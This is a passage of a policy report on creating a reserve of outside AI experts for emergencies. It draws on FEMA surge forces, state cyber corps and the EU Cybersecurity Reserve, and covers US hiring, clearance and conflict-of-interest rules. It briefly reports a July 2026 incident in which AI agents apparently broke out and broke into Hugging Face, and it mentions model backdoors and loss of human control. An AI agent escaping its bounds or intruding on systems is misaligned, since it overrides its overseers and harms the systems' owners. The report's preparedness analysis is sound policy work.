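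The government is also losing technical staff. The administration has pushed thousands of full-time technology workers out of federal jobs, and more than a thousand employees have left CISA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency, according to Wolfram. Not all of those who left CISA were engineers, but they outnumber Tech Force recruits across the whole government by at least two to one. The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, an earlier effort to bring in AI specialists, has also lost people.

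Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists warned in the Washington Sun that outside advisers alone would be a "band aid". The losses are a serious problem for the reserve because its members would depend on permanent staff to call them in and direct them. Federal cyber officials had reported automated AI attacks on government networks the day before the draft page appeared.

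### China's emergency plans

China has started from its existing emergency system. In February 2025, its new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" among the dangers that require monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, at a study session of the Communist Party's Politburo, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes the plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI.

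More detailed guidance followed in September 2025 from TC260, a national standards committee. It sorts incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and backdoors. The guidance uses the four phases of China's general emergency law:

1. Prevention and preparedness
2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
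4. Recovery and reconstruction

This gives companies and officials a common sequence to follow. Officials who have worked on floods or epidemics would already know it, much as US responders know the incident command system. But the guidance is mainly for companies that provide generative AI services, and it does not itself give the government more specialists. Under the guidance, these companies should prepare in advance, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly and review their own response afterwards.

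China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, is one place where specialists in AI incidents might work. With TC260, it published a non-binding AI safety framework that lists loss of human control among the risks. The framework shows that CNCERT has considered the problem, but not that it has the staff to handle a loss-of-control incident.

Zhang and colleagues describe China's preparations as underdeveloped and note that current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. Such policies should reduce the number of incidents, but governments would still need surge staff to respond to those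 that occur.

AI's inclusion in the national plan is therefore evidence that Chinese officials are paying attention to AI incidents and have a legal structure for responding to them, but not that China has funded, staffed or exercised a team to do so.

### Reporting rules and testing institutes

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to their severity. A developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but developers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code also asks these developers to estimate when they might build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk they have defined, so that authorities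 can plan ahead. These estimates could help a government decide which specialists to recruit.

Two US states have also set deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 normally allows 15 days, but requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents.

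Fast reporting would give surge staff more time to act. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, as OpenAI's slow discovery in July showed. Governments also need someone who can understand the report and decide whether to call for help, and a reporting law does not provide that person. The EU has a Cybersecurity Reserve, but it is for cyber incidents in general.

The United Kingdom has a permanent technical team, the AI Security Institute. Its first trends report, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The institute's evaluators have skills that would be valuable in an emergency, but their evaluations are planned, and an emergency could require them to work in shifts, handle evidence and brief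 ministers before they have an answer. Singapore's generative AI evaluation sandbox, which dates from 2023, is also designed for testing AI systems, not for responding to emergencies.

In July 2025 the UK institute reported on an international "joint testing exercise" in which countries tested AI agents rather than rehearsing their own response to an incident. Polaris II, which the World Health Organization held in April 2026, is a closer model for an emergency exercise. It tested how countries shared information, mobilised staff and coordinated across borders during an invented disease outbreak.

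Diplomacy on AI emergencies is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. The chair's statement from a conference held there at the same time called for emergency response systems and, where necessary, international mechanisms for managing crises. Neither document creates an international team that a country could call on.

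### A comparison of 24 countries

The same World Internet Conference report, published in November 2026, compares how ready 24 countries are to manage frontier AI risks. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, China, India and Ethiopia. The researchers checked 130 yes-or-no facts about each country, grouped under 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026.

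For emergency response, they looked for six things:

- an emergency plan that covers AI
- coordination between agencies
- an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024
- a response to a real AI incident since 2024
- a review or improvements after an incident
- evidence that somebody restored the system or checked that corrections worked

Each country then received a grade from S, the highest, down to D. About ten countries, or around 40 per cent, earned an S or an A, which the researchers treat as "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds earned those grades for monitoring risks, and about a quarter for reporting incidents and near misses.

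The ten countries in the 40 per cent figure may not all have held exercises. A country with a plan, a coordination procedure and experience of one real incident could earn an A without holding one, and even an S does not require it. A country that had held an exercise but had no emergency plan could get no more than a C. Because the researchers publish grades only for whole indicators and not for the individual facts, readers cannot tell from a good grade whether a country has held a national exercise.

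A separate indicator on cross-border cooperation is more informative. To earn an S or an A on it, a country must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. It must also have either an agreement to share information about AI risks or a record of issuing joint warnings or guidance with another country. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries qualified, so at most seven did. More may have taken part in an exercise, since a country that did so without meeting the second requirement would receive only a B. The discussion of the results does not name the countries.

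It is also unclear what those exercises tested. The researchers looked for them in the reports of groups such as APCERT, which links computer emergency teams in Asia and the Pacific, so some were probably cyber drills with an AI element. Such drills would give participants little practice in bringing in outside AI specialists.

The comparison relies on public evidence, so a country that keeps its emergency plans secret could receive a low grade. A "no" means only that the researchers found nothing in the sources they checked. The comparison also leaves out military uses of AI, and would probably miss much of a reserve that advised a defence ministry. The researchers warn against treating it as a ranking.

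The bigger problem for surge staffing is that none of the 130 facts concerns a reserve of outside experts. The researchers checked whether countries train civil servants in AI and set aside money for AI governance, but not whether they could bring in specialists during an emergency. A country could therefore earn the top grade for emergency response without having any outside experts available.

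## What do cyber reserves and disaster surge forces show?

No government has publicly called up a reserve of AI experts, so the best evidence on how one might work comes from responses to natural disasters and ordinary cyberattacks. Four programmes in those fields draw on different groups: federal employees on loan, a disaster agency's own on-call staff, volunteers and private companies.

| | Surge Capacity Force (US) | FEMA reservists (US) | Michigan's cyber corps | EU Cybersecurity Reserve |
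|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Federal employees from outside FEMA | On-call FEMA employees, many with other jobs | Unpaid volunteers | 47 private companies |
| Vetting | Background investigation, supervisor's approval | FEMA certification | Skills tests, background check, employer's support | Checks on ownership, conflicts of interest and experience |
| Training | Basic emergency courses | At least one disaster skill | Up to 10 days a year | Left to the companies |
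| Who activates it | Secretary of homeland security | FEMA | State technology department | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Use | 2012 and 2017, as of 2020 | First to go to disasters | A handful of call-ups by 2022 | Moldova; other uses are secret |
| Cost | $109 million set aside for 2017 | Wages while deployed | $3 million a year proposed in 2016 | €36 million for 2025–2027 |
| Main known failure | No list of volunteers outside DHS | Too few people free in late 2024 | Missing background checks | No public results |

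### Federal employees on loan

Congress authorised the Surge Capacity Force in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, to give FEMA extra people in a catastrophe. A 2020 audit by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inspector general, *FEMA Needs to Effectively Designate Volunteers and Manage the Surge Capacity Force*, describes the force's four tiers. FEMA's own staff fill the first two and go to disasters first. Trained employees from the rest of DHS make up the third tier, and untrained employees of other federal agencies make up the fourth.

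DHS sent more than 1,100 people from the third tier after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. A larger deployment followed in 2017, when three hurricanes and the California wildfires created what GAO's *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018) called unprecedented demand for federal help. DHS activated the force on 28 August, according to FEMA's *DHS Activates Surge Capacity Force to Support Response to Tropical Storm Harvey* (2017). In September the acting secretary opened it to every cabinet agency for the first time. In all, 4,063 people served, 2,740 from eight parts of DHS and 1,323 from 34 other agencies. That was more than three times the number sent after Sandy, Federal News Network reported.

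Volunteers for the DHS hurricane relief surge force needed their supervisor's permission and went to Anniston, Alabama, for training and an assignment, according to Government Executive's *DHS Seeks Volunteers From Other Agencies to Join Hurricane Relief Surge Force* (2017). They then spent up to 45 days in the disaster area. Their home agencies kept paying their normal salaries, and FEMA reimbursed the agencies only for overtime and travel. FEMA set aside $109 million for these reimbursements, or about $27,000 per volunteer.

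FEMA had prepared for volunteers from DHS but not for those from other agencies. It had identified qualified people within DHS, entered them in a database and asked for updates every quarter. It had no list for the other agencies and no named contact in any of them. Many of their officials had never heard of the force, and those who became contacts did not know that they were supposed to pick volunteers. The Washington Examiner's *DHS asks all federal agencies to volunteer for hurricane response team* reported at the time that it was impossible to say exactly how many people were eligible.

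The inspector general describes a "domino effect" in which agencies named volunteers late, the volunteers started training late, and FEMA eventually waived the training to get them into the field. Comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of preparation, because employees of other agencies were also less familiar with FEMA. But both groups worked for the same government, on the same terms, in the same emergency, and only the unprepared group was hard for FEMA to get into the field quickly.

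It is unknown whether the 4,063 people did much good. FEMA counted the force as a success if it supplied as many people as FEMA's teams had asked for, and had no formal way to collect feedback. Its own review concluded that the force "met its intent on injecting staff into operations", but gave no details to support this. FEMA also reimbursed agencies without asking for timesheets or travel records. The following October, it still had about $14 million committed to assignments that nobody was billing for.

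An AI reserve could easily repeat the mistake of measuring turnout. Ten specialists could arrive within two days and spend the next week waiting for access to the model. An agency would learn more by recording when each person started useful work and whether the people directing the response used their work.

### FEMA's own reservists

FEMA's reservists are temporary employees. FEMA trains and certifies them in at least one disaster skill and calls them up when it needs them. Many have other jobs, as would members of the planned US AI reserve.

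For years, reservists risked losing those jobs when they deployed, until U.S. Congress' *Civilian Reservist Emergency Workforce Act of 2021* (2022), known as the CREW Act, protected them. The act amends the main federal disaster law and the law that protects military reservists' jobs, according to U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-44*. FEMA explains that employers may not dismiss reservists for deploying to a federally declared disaster or discriminate against them for being reservists. Reservists may also take time off to train. The law covers public and private employers of any size, including foreign companies doing business in the United States.

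AI reservists would not get these protections automatically. The CREW Act is for FEMA reservists at events covered by the disaster law, and an AI incident might never lead to a disaster declaration. Congress would have to extend the act to AI reservists. It would be worth including the right to time off for training, because reservists who can leave work only for real emergencies cannot attend exercises. Job protection also has limits, since a researcher at an AI company may worry less about being fired than about a fast-moving project going on without them.

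Job protection also can't make up for having too few staff. On 1 November 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 4 per cent of FEMA's incident management workforce was available to deploy, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Several emergencies close together can thus use up even a large on-call workforce. The figure isn't evidence that the CREW Act failed, since most of the others were presumably already working on disasters.

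GAO found that FEMA's active staff has since fallen, from about 25,800 on 1 January 2025 to 23,350 on 1 June. Of those who left, 1,465 did so through a voluntary programme. These figures cover the whole agency, not just reservists.

Headcounts may also overstate what FEMA can do. GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce* reported that the agency's labels for staff qualifications were unreliable, which made work harder for field managers. GAO also counted how many staff declined to deploy in the 2017 and 2018 disaster seasons. An AI reserve would face both problems with far fewer people, so each wrong label or refusal would matter more.

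### Volunteers in Michigan

Michigan founded its Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013 but did not use it for years, even though the volunteers had passed tests and taken courses. Only a governor's declaration of a cyber emergency could activate the corps, and no governor made one, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan governor signs volunteer cyber corps bill* (2017). Route Fifty's *Fighting cyberattacks with volunteers* (2017) notes that smaller breaches continued in the meantime.

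A 2017 law removed the requirement. The National Governors Association's *Re-Envisioning State Cyber Response Capabilities* (2022) describes the replacement process. The victim texts a dispatcher at the state police's cyber centre, and officials discuss whether a criminal investigation is needed and who should be involved. If they agree to use the corps, its manager picks volunteers by skill, location and availability. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Cyber Civilian Corps Act* (2017), each volunteer must accept in writing and may refuse for any reason.

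Even so, by mid-2022 Michigan had used its volunteer cyber corps only a handful of times in nine years, and the longest response lasted two weeks. The corps responded to three attacks on local governments in 2019, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Michigan's volunteer cyber corps expands despite critical audit report*. It would not say whether it had repelled those attacks, because it had signed confidentiality agreements with the victims.

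Applicants to the corps need two years of security experience, a basic certification, evidence of their employer's support and a clean background check. They must also pass four of five tests. Each test has 20 questions, a ten-minute limit and a pass mark of 85 per cent, and some applicants give up partway through the tests. Members commit up to ten days a year to training and exercises. State of Michigan's *MiCyberCorps*, the recruitment page for the renamed corps, still lists that commitment. In return, members get expensive courses and certificates for free.

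The corps vetted volunteers less strictly than the law required. The 2017 law forbids volunteers to train until their background checks are complete, according to the Michigan Legislature. In 2019 the state's auditor general found that 35 of the 99 volunteers had not had a background check. The corps had been letting people who passed the skills tests join its calls and training sessions without one. Two volunteers later failed their checks and lost their status. The auditor also found training problems and late reports on volunteers' work, according to WCMU's *State says volunteer cyber-security corps program faces "growing pains"* (2019).

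After the audit, Michigan's corps removed dozens of inactive people from its list. Its manager had expected it to grow to 120 members within two months, but by May 2022 it had 64. A state commission had wanted 200 members and $3 million a year in state funding for two years. Michigan's experience is a reason to be sceptical of any headcount for an AI reserve until somebody has checked who is vetted, trained and still interested.

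### Other volunteer cyber units

Six US states have active volunteer cyber corps, according to Aspen Digital's *States Are Leading on Cyber Volunteering*. Ohio and Wisconsin made different choices from Michigan.

Ohio put its reserve under the state's National Guard and kept the rule that the governor must activate it. By June 2022 the reserve had 80 members and had gone on two missions. The first, in February 2021, followed a ransomware attack on a government agency. It needed only one volunteer, and Ohio chose one who knew the affected network equipment. He worked remotely with the National Guard for four days and restored the network. The second needed six volunteers for several weeks.

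The one-person mission may be the closest precedent for how an AI reserve would help. The reserve added a skill that was missing from the National Guard's team, which worked under the Guard's authority. This single case suggests that a reserve doesn't have to be large if its managers know precisely what each member can do.

Wisconsin had the most volunteers of the three states, partly because it invited organisations to join after helping them. It had 216 in 2022, but only 62 were qualified to respond to incidents. The programme had received an average of nearly $600,000 a year, or almost $10,000 per qualified responder, though the money also paid for other training and equipment. Each response team includes at least one person who has never been on a mission. Between incidents, volunteers check the security of local governments, schools and libraries, so they practise on real systems and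 get to know the people they may later help.

The best-known foreign example is Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit, often called the Cyber Defence League. Estonia created it in 2008, after a three-week cyberattack from Russia, and its volunteers are mostly security professionals from private companies. The National Governors Association does not say how many members the unit has, how they train or how often Estonia has called them up, so this example gives less evidence than Michigan's audit about how such a unit performs.

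### Private companies under contract in the EU

Under its Cyber Solidarity Act, which came into force in February 2025, the European Union pays companies in advance to be ready instead of recruiting individuals. That August, the European Commission put ENISA in charge of running the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, with €36 million (European Commission, *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025). The money is for 2025 to 2027 (ENISA, 2025), but the end date can change.

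The reserve included 47 companies in June 2026, according to *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks* (Poireault, 2026). Each had passed a check on who controls it. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, companies must be controlled by EU member states or their nationals, or by those of certain other eligible countries. They must also show that they have done similar work before, that their equipment is secure and that their structure is unlikely to create conflicts of interest. Their staff need security clearances where a country requires them.

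If an attack shuts down several hospitals, they must go through their country's cyber authorities to get help from ENISA. The authorities' request must describe the likely impact, the help they want and what they have already done. ENISA has to reply within 48 hours. If several countries ask at once, it ranks the requests by factors such as the severity of the incident and the risk that it will spread across borders. The authorities and the company providing the help then sign an agreement, which is based on an ENISA template and must cover liability.

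ENISA must answer within 48 hours, but that limit doesn't cover how soon the responders arrive. The law requires companies to be able to start "within a short timeframe" but sets no specific deadline. ENISA has already done the procurement, though, and the template saves lawyers from writing a contract from scratch while the hospitals are down.

The EU also has a sensible answer to the problem that left Michigan's volunteers idle. If nobody uses the time a company has promised for incident response, the company can provide exercises or training instead. Governments get something for their money in a quiet year, and responders meet the authorities who may later call them.

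There is little public evidence of how well the reserve works. The European Union authorised support for Moldova in July 2025, and the reserve helped the country around its parliamentary elections that September. By May 2026 Moldova was still the only country outside the EU to have benefited, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. Ukraine gained access in June. ENISA told the same news service that it could not give details of services or users. Recipients must write a report on the results and lessons within two months, but it goes to EU bodies and cyber authorities, not to the public.

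### What an AI reserve could copy

The four programmes free people from their usual work in different ways. FEMA's reservists have a legal right to leave their jobs when called up, while federal volunteers need a supervisor's permission. Michigan asks for evidence of the employer's support before anyone joins. Ohio's volunteers can take leave because the state treats them like members of the National Guard on active duty, and it pays them when they respond to an incident. The EU hires the employer, so it doesn't have to arrange for individuals to take leave.

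Employer permission is the weakest of these arrangements for AI, because a company can withdraw it in a crisis. Michigan's free courses would not persuade a leading AI company to release staff either. A legal right to leave would suit academics and staff of non-profit groups. Companies could instead sign contracts in advance that name the roles they will release, the notice they need and what happens if they are dealing with the same emergency. Few contracts could force a company to release its best people, but the government would at least know whom it could not count on.

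A reserve's activation rule matters as much as its people. Michigan and Ohio show that a rule written for catastrophes can prevent a reserve from being deployed to incidents where it could help. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might have been such a case, since it was not a catastrophe but specialists could have helped trace the agents. An AI reserve should therefore be able to send one or two people at a victim's request, without a declared emergency. A larger call-up could still require a senior official's approval.

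If the threshold is low, private security firms may object to free competition, which is partly why Wisconsin helps private companies only if they run critical infrastructure. Employers may also tire of frequent requests for their staff. But every reserve here that published a mission count had too few missions to learn much from, so overuse is a less likely problem than underuse.

Liability also needs to be settled beforehand. Michigan's law protects volunteers from negligence claims for work within the programme. In the EU, the Commission, ENISA and the authorities that use the reserve have no contractual liability for damage to third parties. AI responders may have to recommend shutting down a system that other customers depend on, and they will give better advice if they already know who would pay for the damage.

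The value of regular contact is harder to judge. Michigan's volunteers meet online every month and in person every quarter, but their list still filled up with inactive members. FEMA's quarterly updates from other parts of DHS seem to have worked better, since it could deploy those people quickly. The difference may be that FEMA had somebody checking its list, while Michigan's managers let theirs grow. Meetings are still worth holding, but a real task is probably a better test of who will respond when called. An AI reserve could ask members once a year to review an agency's incident plan or help with a model evaluation.

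Michigan's corps has no close link to law enforcement, and its leaders worry that a volunteer could accidentally interfere with evidence, although they know of no case of this happening. An AI specialist who restarts a model to see what it does could cause the same problem.

### What is different about AI

The biggest difference between cyber reserves and an AI reserve is the number of qualified people available. The world's cybersecurity workforce grew by 700,000 in one year, according to the National Governors Association, yet Michigan struggled to keep more than 60 active volunteers. Frontier AI companies employ only hundreds of safety and security researchers. An AI reserve is national, so it can recruit more widely than a state, and it needs fewer people. But the pool of qualified people is too small for it to lose a third of its list to neglected paperwork.

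General help is also less useful in an AI incident than after a hurricane. FEMA could still use people whose training it had waived, because a federal employee with little training can hand out supplies or help survivors with forms. But somebody who has never examined a large model will not find a backdoor in one, and adding untrained people to the technical side of an AI response would mostly give the specialists more people to supervise.

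The experts may also work for the company whose product caused the incident. If one of the 47 companies in the EU's reserve has a conflict of interest, ENISA can turn to the other 46. But excluding one frontier AI company could remove a large share of an AI reserve, including nearly everyone who knows the system. Many of the remaining experts would work for competitors, which might benefit from a harsh verdict or from seeing the company's technology.

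The EU's approach to conflicts of interest would not fully solve this, because it examines a company's structure when the company applies, whereas the conflict in an AI incident depends on whose model has failed. An AI reserve would need a second check at each call-up, and it would have to be quick, or it would cancel out the time saved by vetting people in advance. That check would have been difficult at first during the July incident because nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, so an OpenAI employee could have passed it and then found evidence against OpenAI.

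Ownership would be a further problem for an EU AI reserve. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so the ownership test that the cyber companies passed could exclude the people who know the most capable models. Europe could relax the test for AI, or rely on universities and public institutes, which have less experience with those models.

AI companies may all need their own experts at the same time. Federal offices can lend staff after a hurricane in Florida because most offices elsewhere stay open, but a flaw common to several companies' models would occupy all their security teams at once. Separate disasters can quickly exhaust a workforce, as FEMA's 4 per cent figure shows, and a shared flaw could do so in a day.

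Some cyber volunteers can work remotely, as the one on Ohio's first mission did. AI reservists may not be able to if the evidence is classified or includes a stolen model's weights. They would then need an approved computer, a secure room and a way to get there. Ohio's leaders said their greatest difficulty was the paperwork before a member's first mission, even though it has to be done only once. An AI reserve should finish that paperwork when people join. It should also list several people for each rare skill, in case the first has a conflict of interest, is busy or is unwilling to come.

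## Who should serve, and on what legal terms?

The people who know a frontier AI model best usually work for the company that built it, and many of them own shares in that company. The hardest question about who belongs in a reserve is whether a government should call on these people during an AI incident. Each legal route into the US government also admits different people on different terms. The evidence on these routes comes from legal analysis, interviews and other fields, not from AI incidents.

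### Should company employees serve?

Staff at frontier developers work every day with the systems most likely to be involved in a crisis. Together they have nearly all the skills in the eight categories that O'Brien and colleagues describe. An academic may understand the theory of backdoors better than anyone but never have worked on a frontier-scale model. A government that excluded company employees would lose most of the people with that experience.

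The risk of corporate influence may also be smaller than in an ordinary government placement. O'Brien and colleagues argue that surge staff would mostly solve defined technical problems, such as finding out why a system failed, and would do little work on policy or regulation. They would also leave after days or weeks, which would give them few chances to favour an employer.

Recruiting responders from AI companies can create conflicts of interest. A researcher whose savings are mostly in one company's shares could lose a great deal if responders blame that company's model. Even an honest researcher in that position could bias the response by finding the explanation that spares the company slightly more convincing. The company also has its own reasons to take part. Helping the government could limit the damage to its reputation, and its staff might learn what officials know about the company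 or see a competitor's technology.

Technical work is also less neutral than the argument for using company employees implies. After the July 2026 incident, one technical question was whether OpenAI's training had encouraged its agents to break out. The answer could affect lawsuits, state investigations and the company's value.

US officials have raised similar concerns in other fields. Senator Chuck Grassley launched a review of a programme that lets privately employed people work in federal agencies. In 2022 the inspector general of the Federal Trade Commission reported that the agency had no documented process for finding and recruiting its unpaid experts and consultants, whose number had risen from two to nine. GAO has called for better data on special government employees, the status that members of DOGE held. None of this proves that an outside expert biased a decision, but an agency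 that can't explain how it chose its experts will struggle to defend them against accusations of bias.

Officials have said that the planned US reserve would admit company employees but keep them away from matters involving their own employer. This is a sensible compromise, but it is weakest when only one company understands the system, because hardly anyone else can then check what its staff tell investigators.

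Among other sources of recruits, O'Brien and colleagues think federally funded research centres, such as those run by RAND and MITRE, are the easiest place to start, because they already work under government contracts and employ many citizens with clearances. Non-profit researchers tend to expect lower pay than company staff. Doctoral students are less likely to own shares that create a conflict of interest, although academics are less used to working in emergencies. Some good independent researchers have only a bachelor's degree, so requiring a doctorate would exclude them.

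### Legal routes into the US government

An agency can borrow experts from their employers, appoint them directly, or contract for their services. Special government employee status relaxes some ethics rules for people an agency has appointed, but it isn't a separate way to bring them in.

| Route | Who can use it | Who pays | Main limits | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act loan | Staff of universities, research centres and non-profits | Lender, agency or both | No for-profit companies; the lender can end the loan | Three to six months, sometimes a year |
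| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Agency, or the employer if the expert waives government pay | No work that regular staff do | Could be short, but internal reviews cause delay |
| Schedule A appointment | Mostly anyone; some versions are only for academics | Agency | The version for urgent needs ends after 60 days | Usually weeks or months |
| Special government employee status | People appointed by another route | Agency, employer or both | At most 130 days expected in a year | Depends on the other route |
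| Contract | Staff of the contractor, including AI companies | Agency pays the contractor | No government decisions | Several months for a new contract; weeks for an order under an existing one |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act is the most flexible route on pay. The lending organisation and the agency can split a salary however they like, and a foundation can cover it. Borrowed staff can lead projects and can work on call. But the act excludes independent researchers and for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. It is unclear whether OpenAI qualifies, because it has both non-profit and for-profit parts. An agency can certify a new organisation as a lender only when it has a particular person to borrow. The certification is then permanent and can apply across the government, so borrowing one person now from each likely lender would save time later.

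Agencies can appoint employees of AI companies as experts or consultants. Experts can stay on call for years, and those who waive government pay may keep their employer's salary. Legal experts warn in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* that ethics rules still apply to people who waive pay. Regulations forbid agencies to appoint experts to do regular employees' work or to fill in during staff shortages, which comes close to forbidding surge staffing. An agency could justify appointing a specialist to search a model for a backdoor if none of its staff can, but CAISI might struggle to justify extra evaluators because its own staff already evaluate models.

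Schedule A is a list of positions that agencies may fill without the usual competitive examination. One entry covers any "critical hiring need", including extra people for work an agency already does. O'Brien and colleagues think an agency could conceivably hire people this way within days or a couple of weeks. But the appointment lasts 30 days and the agency can extend it only once, for another 30, so it doesn't work for keeping people on standby. Other entries suit a reserve better, such as those that let agencies consult scientific experts intermittently or employ university faculty for up to 130 days a year. The agency has to pay Schedule A staff itself, normally on the ordinary federal scale.

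Before appointing an expert as a special government employee, an agency must estimate in good faith that they will stay within the 130-day limit. The expert may then take a government salary and a company salary for the same day, which the law forbids for nearly all regular employees. This makes service affordable, but it also keeps the expert on the payroll of a company that may have a stake in the outcome of the incident.

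The status leaves the most serious conflict rules in place. Criminal law still forbids experts to take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's. They may also never represent anyone before the government on a specific case they worked on as officials. MIT's lawyers interpret this cautiously and tell staff they cannot work on the same matter at all after returning to the university. A researcher who has built a career on one kind of AI failure might well refuse to serve on those terms.

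Most of these personal rules do not apply to experts hired through a contract, because they remain company employees. The agency must still prevent company-level conflicts of interest, such as an unfair advantage in winning later work. Contractors can analyse and advise, but they cannot make decisions for the government. Agencies often use contracts that fix the terms first and let them order work later. Each order then takes weeks, or up to two months. In urgent cases an agency may skip full competition for a new contract, but it would still have to find the experts and clear them.

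Zero-hour arrangements remove more of the delay because the agency clears an expert and issues a badge in advance, then pays only for the hours it uses. The agency can set these up through an appointment or a contract. For a standing reserve under current law, the best combination is probably on-call expert appointments with special government employee status for company staff, and loans of staff from universities and non-profits.

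### Security clearances

Besides the three to six months for expedited hiring, an expert may have to wait for a security clearance. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, according to O'Brien and colleagues. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly controlled intelligence can take from six months to over a year, partly because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, colleagues and neighbours. If an agency started hiring and clearing an expert on the first day of an incident, it would probably be over before the expert arrived.

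Those figures date from 2025 and may already be too high. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US clearance agency is trying to have AI make many of the small decisions in a background check and pass the results to a human. If checks do shrink from months to hours, the remaining delay will come from deciding whether to grant a clearance and getting other agencies to accept it.

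Getting other agencies to accept a member's clearance is a serious problem for a reserve, because one agency may clear a member whom another needs. Experts told O'Brien and colleagues that people who already hold a high enough clearance can still wait weeks or months when they move between agencies. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that the holder can do little useful work. A reserve's organisers should therefore ask the agencies most likely to need help to agree in advance which clearances they will accept.

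Vetting people before an incident keeps clearance delays from slowing the response, but it doesn't help those who cannot get a clearance at all. Non-citizens are the largest such group. In 2022, 59 per cent of AI-related doctorates from US institutions went to people who were not US citizens, and many researchers at frontier AI companies are foreign nationals. Agencies can sometimes give non-citizens limited access to classified material, and one Schedule A entry allows an agency to hire them when it can't find a qualified citizen, but neither gives them a clearance.

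Drug rules also exclude some citizens. Illegal drug use in the year before an application often disqualifies the applicant, even if the drug was marijuana and the state allows it. Some agencies overlook drug use from several years ago, while others tolerate almost none. O'Brien and colleagues want agencies to adopt common guidelines, with shorter review periods or formal waivers for people with rare skills.

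A reserve could use more of these people if it had a group of members without clearances. Much of the evidence in July belonged to two private companies, so a foreign researcher could have helped compare their logs without seeing any government secrets. Members without clearances would be less useful after an attack on a military system. The reserve that OPM's draft page described would not include anyone without a clearance.

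### Limiting conflicts of interest

An information barrier keeps a reservist away from particular files and meetings. It could stop a reservist who works for one company from seeing a rival's bid for a government contract while both companies help with the same incident. It would not work for a reservist assigned to examine the rival's model, because the model itself is the secret. An academic or non-profit researcher would be a better choice for that task.

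Agencies can also waive some conflict-of-interest rules for a particular person. Deciding case by case is slow in an emergency, but ethics lawyers could do much of the work when a reservist joins and finish once they know which company is involved. Selling any shares that create a conflict would be a cleaner solution, but few people would do that for two weeks' work. Even shares that an employee has been promised but does not yet own can create a conflict.

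O'Brien and colleagues suggest that Congress could forbid company employees to make policy or write rules, shorten their assignments, or require agencies to report to Congress when they use such staff. These limits would stop the most obvious abuses but would do less about technical advice with large consequences, such as advice on whether to shut down a widely used model. A permanent official should make that decision after hearing from at least one expert with no stake in the company.

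Congress could replace the existing hiring routes with a single hiring authority for AI emergencies. It often writes such authorities in a sentence or two, as when it let the State Department appoint up to 25 people to cyber positions. A new authority could cover company employees, allow higher pay and spare hiring managers from arguing about whose work counts as "regular". OPM could create a narrower version more quickly under Schedule A, but it has little power over pay. Neither version would by itself speed up security clearances or change the criminal law on conflicts of interest.

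If Congress let agencies use the authority only during a declared emergency, it would prevent them from recruiting in advance, which is the authority's main purpose. The restriction could also encourage officials to stretch the meaning of "emergency".

The Defense Department can already borrow people from companies through the Public-Private Talent Exchange, which Congress approved in the defence act for 2017. O'Brien and colleagues treat the programme's survival as evidence that a government can reconcile such loans with ethics rules, and they want more research into how it does so. The programme shows that these exchanges are legally workable, but its survival alone is weak evidence that they avoid undue influence.

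### The proposed National AI Reserve Corps

Before the president ordered work on a reserve in June 2026, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a National AI Reserve Corps that would combine many of these measures. Its members would come from companies, universities, research centres and non-profits, and would serve as special government employees. A national AI incident coordinator might lead the permanent office that runs the corps. Congress would provide a dedicated budget, and agencies that used reservists could reimburse the office.

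The proposal compares four possible hosts:

- **The White House** has prestige that could attract recruits, but it has little capacity to run operations, and a new president could drop the programme.
- **The Department of Energy** has many scientists and long experience of working with outside researchers, but emergency response is not its main job.
- **The Department of Homeland Security** has the legal powers and has run a surge force before. However, several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less likely to join a programme it sponsored, because of its bureaucracy and the work it does.
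- **The National Institute of Standards and Technology**, which contains CAISI, understands the technology but has little experience of crises.

Homeland Security looks like the strongest host, but a reserve is of little use if the best-qualified people refuse to join. The evidence of such refusals comes from a small set of interviews, so it would be worth surveying likely recruits before choosing a host. The president's order gives the lead to OPM, which was not on the list of possible hosts. OPM can create hiring authorities and may deter fewer researchers, but it does not respond to emergencies, so another agency would have to direct the reservists.

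### When employers need the same people

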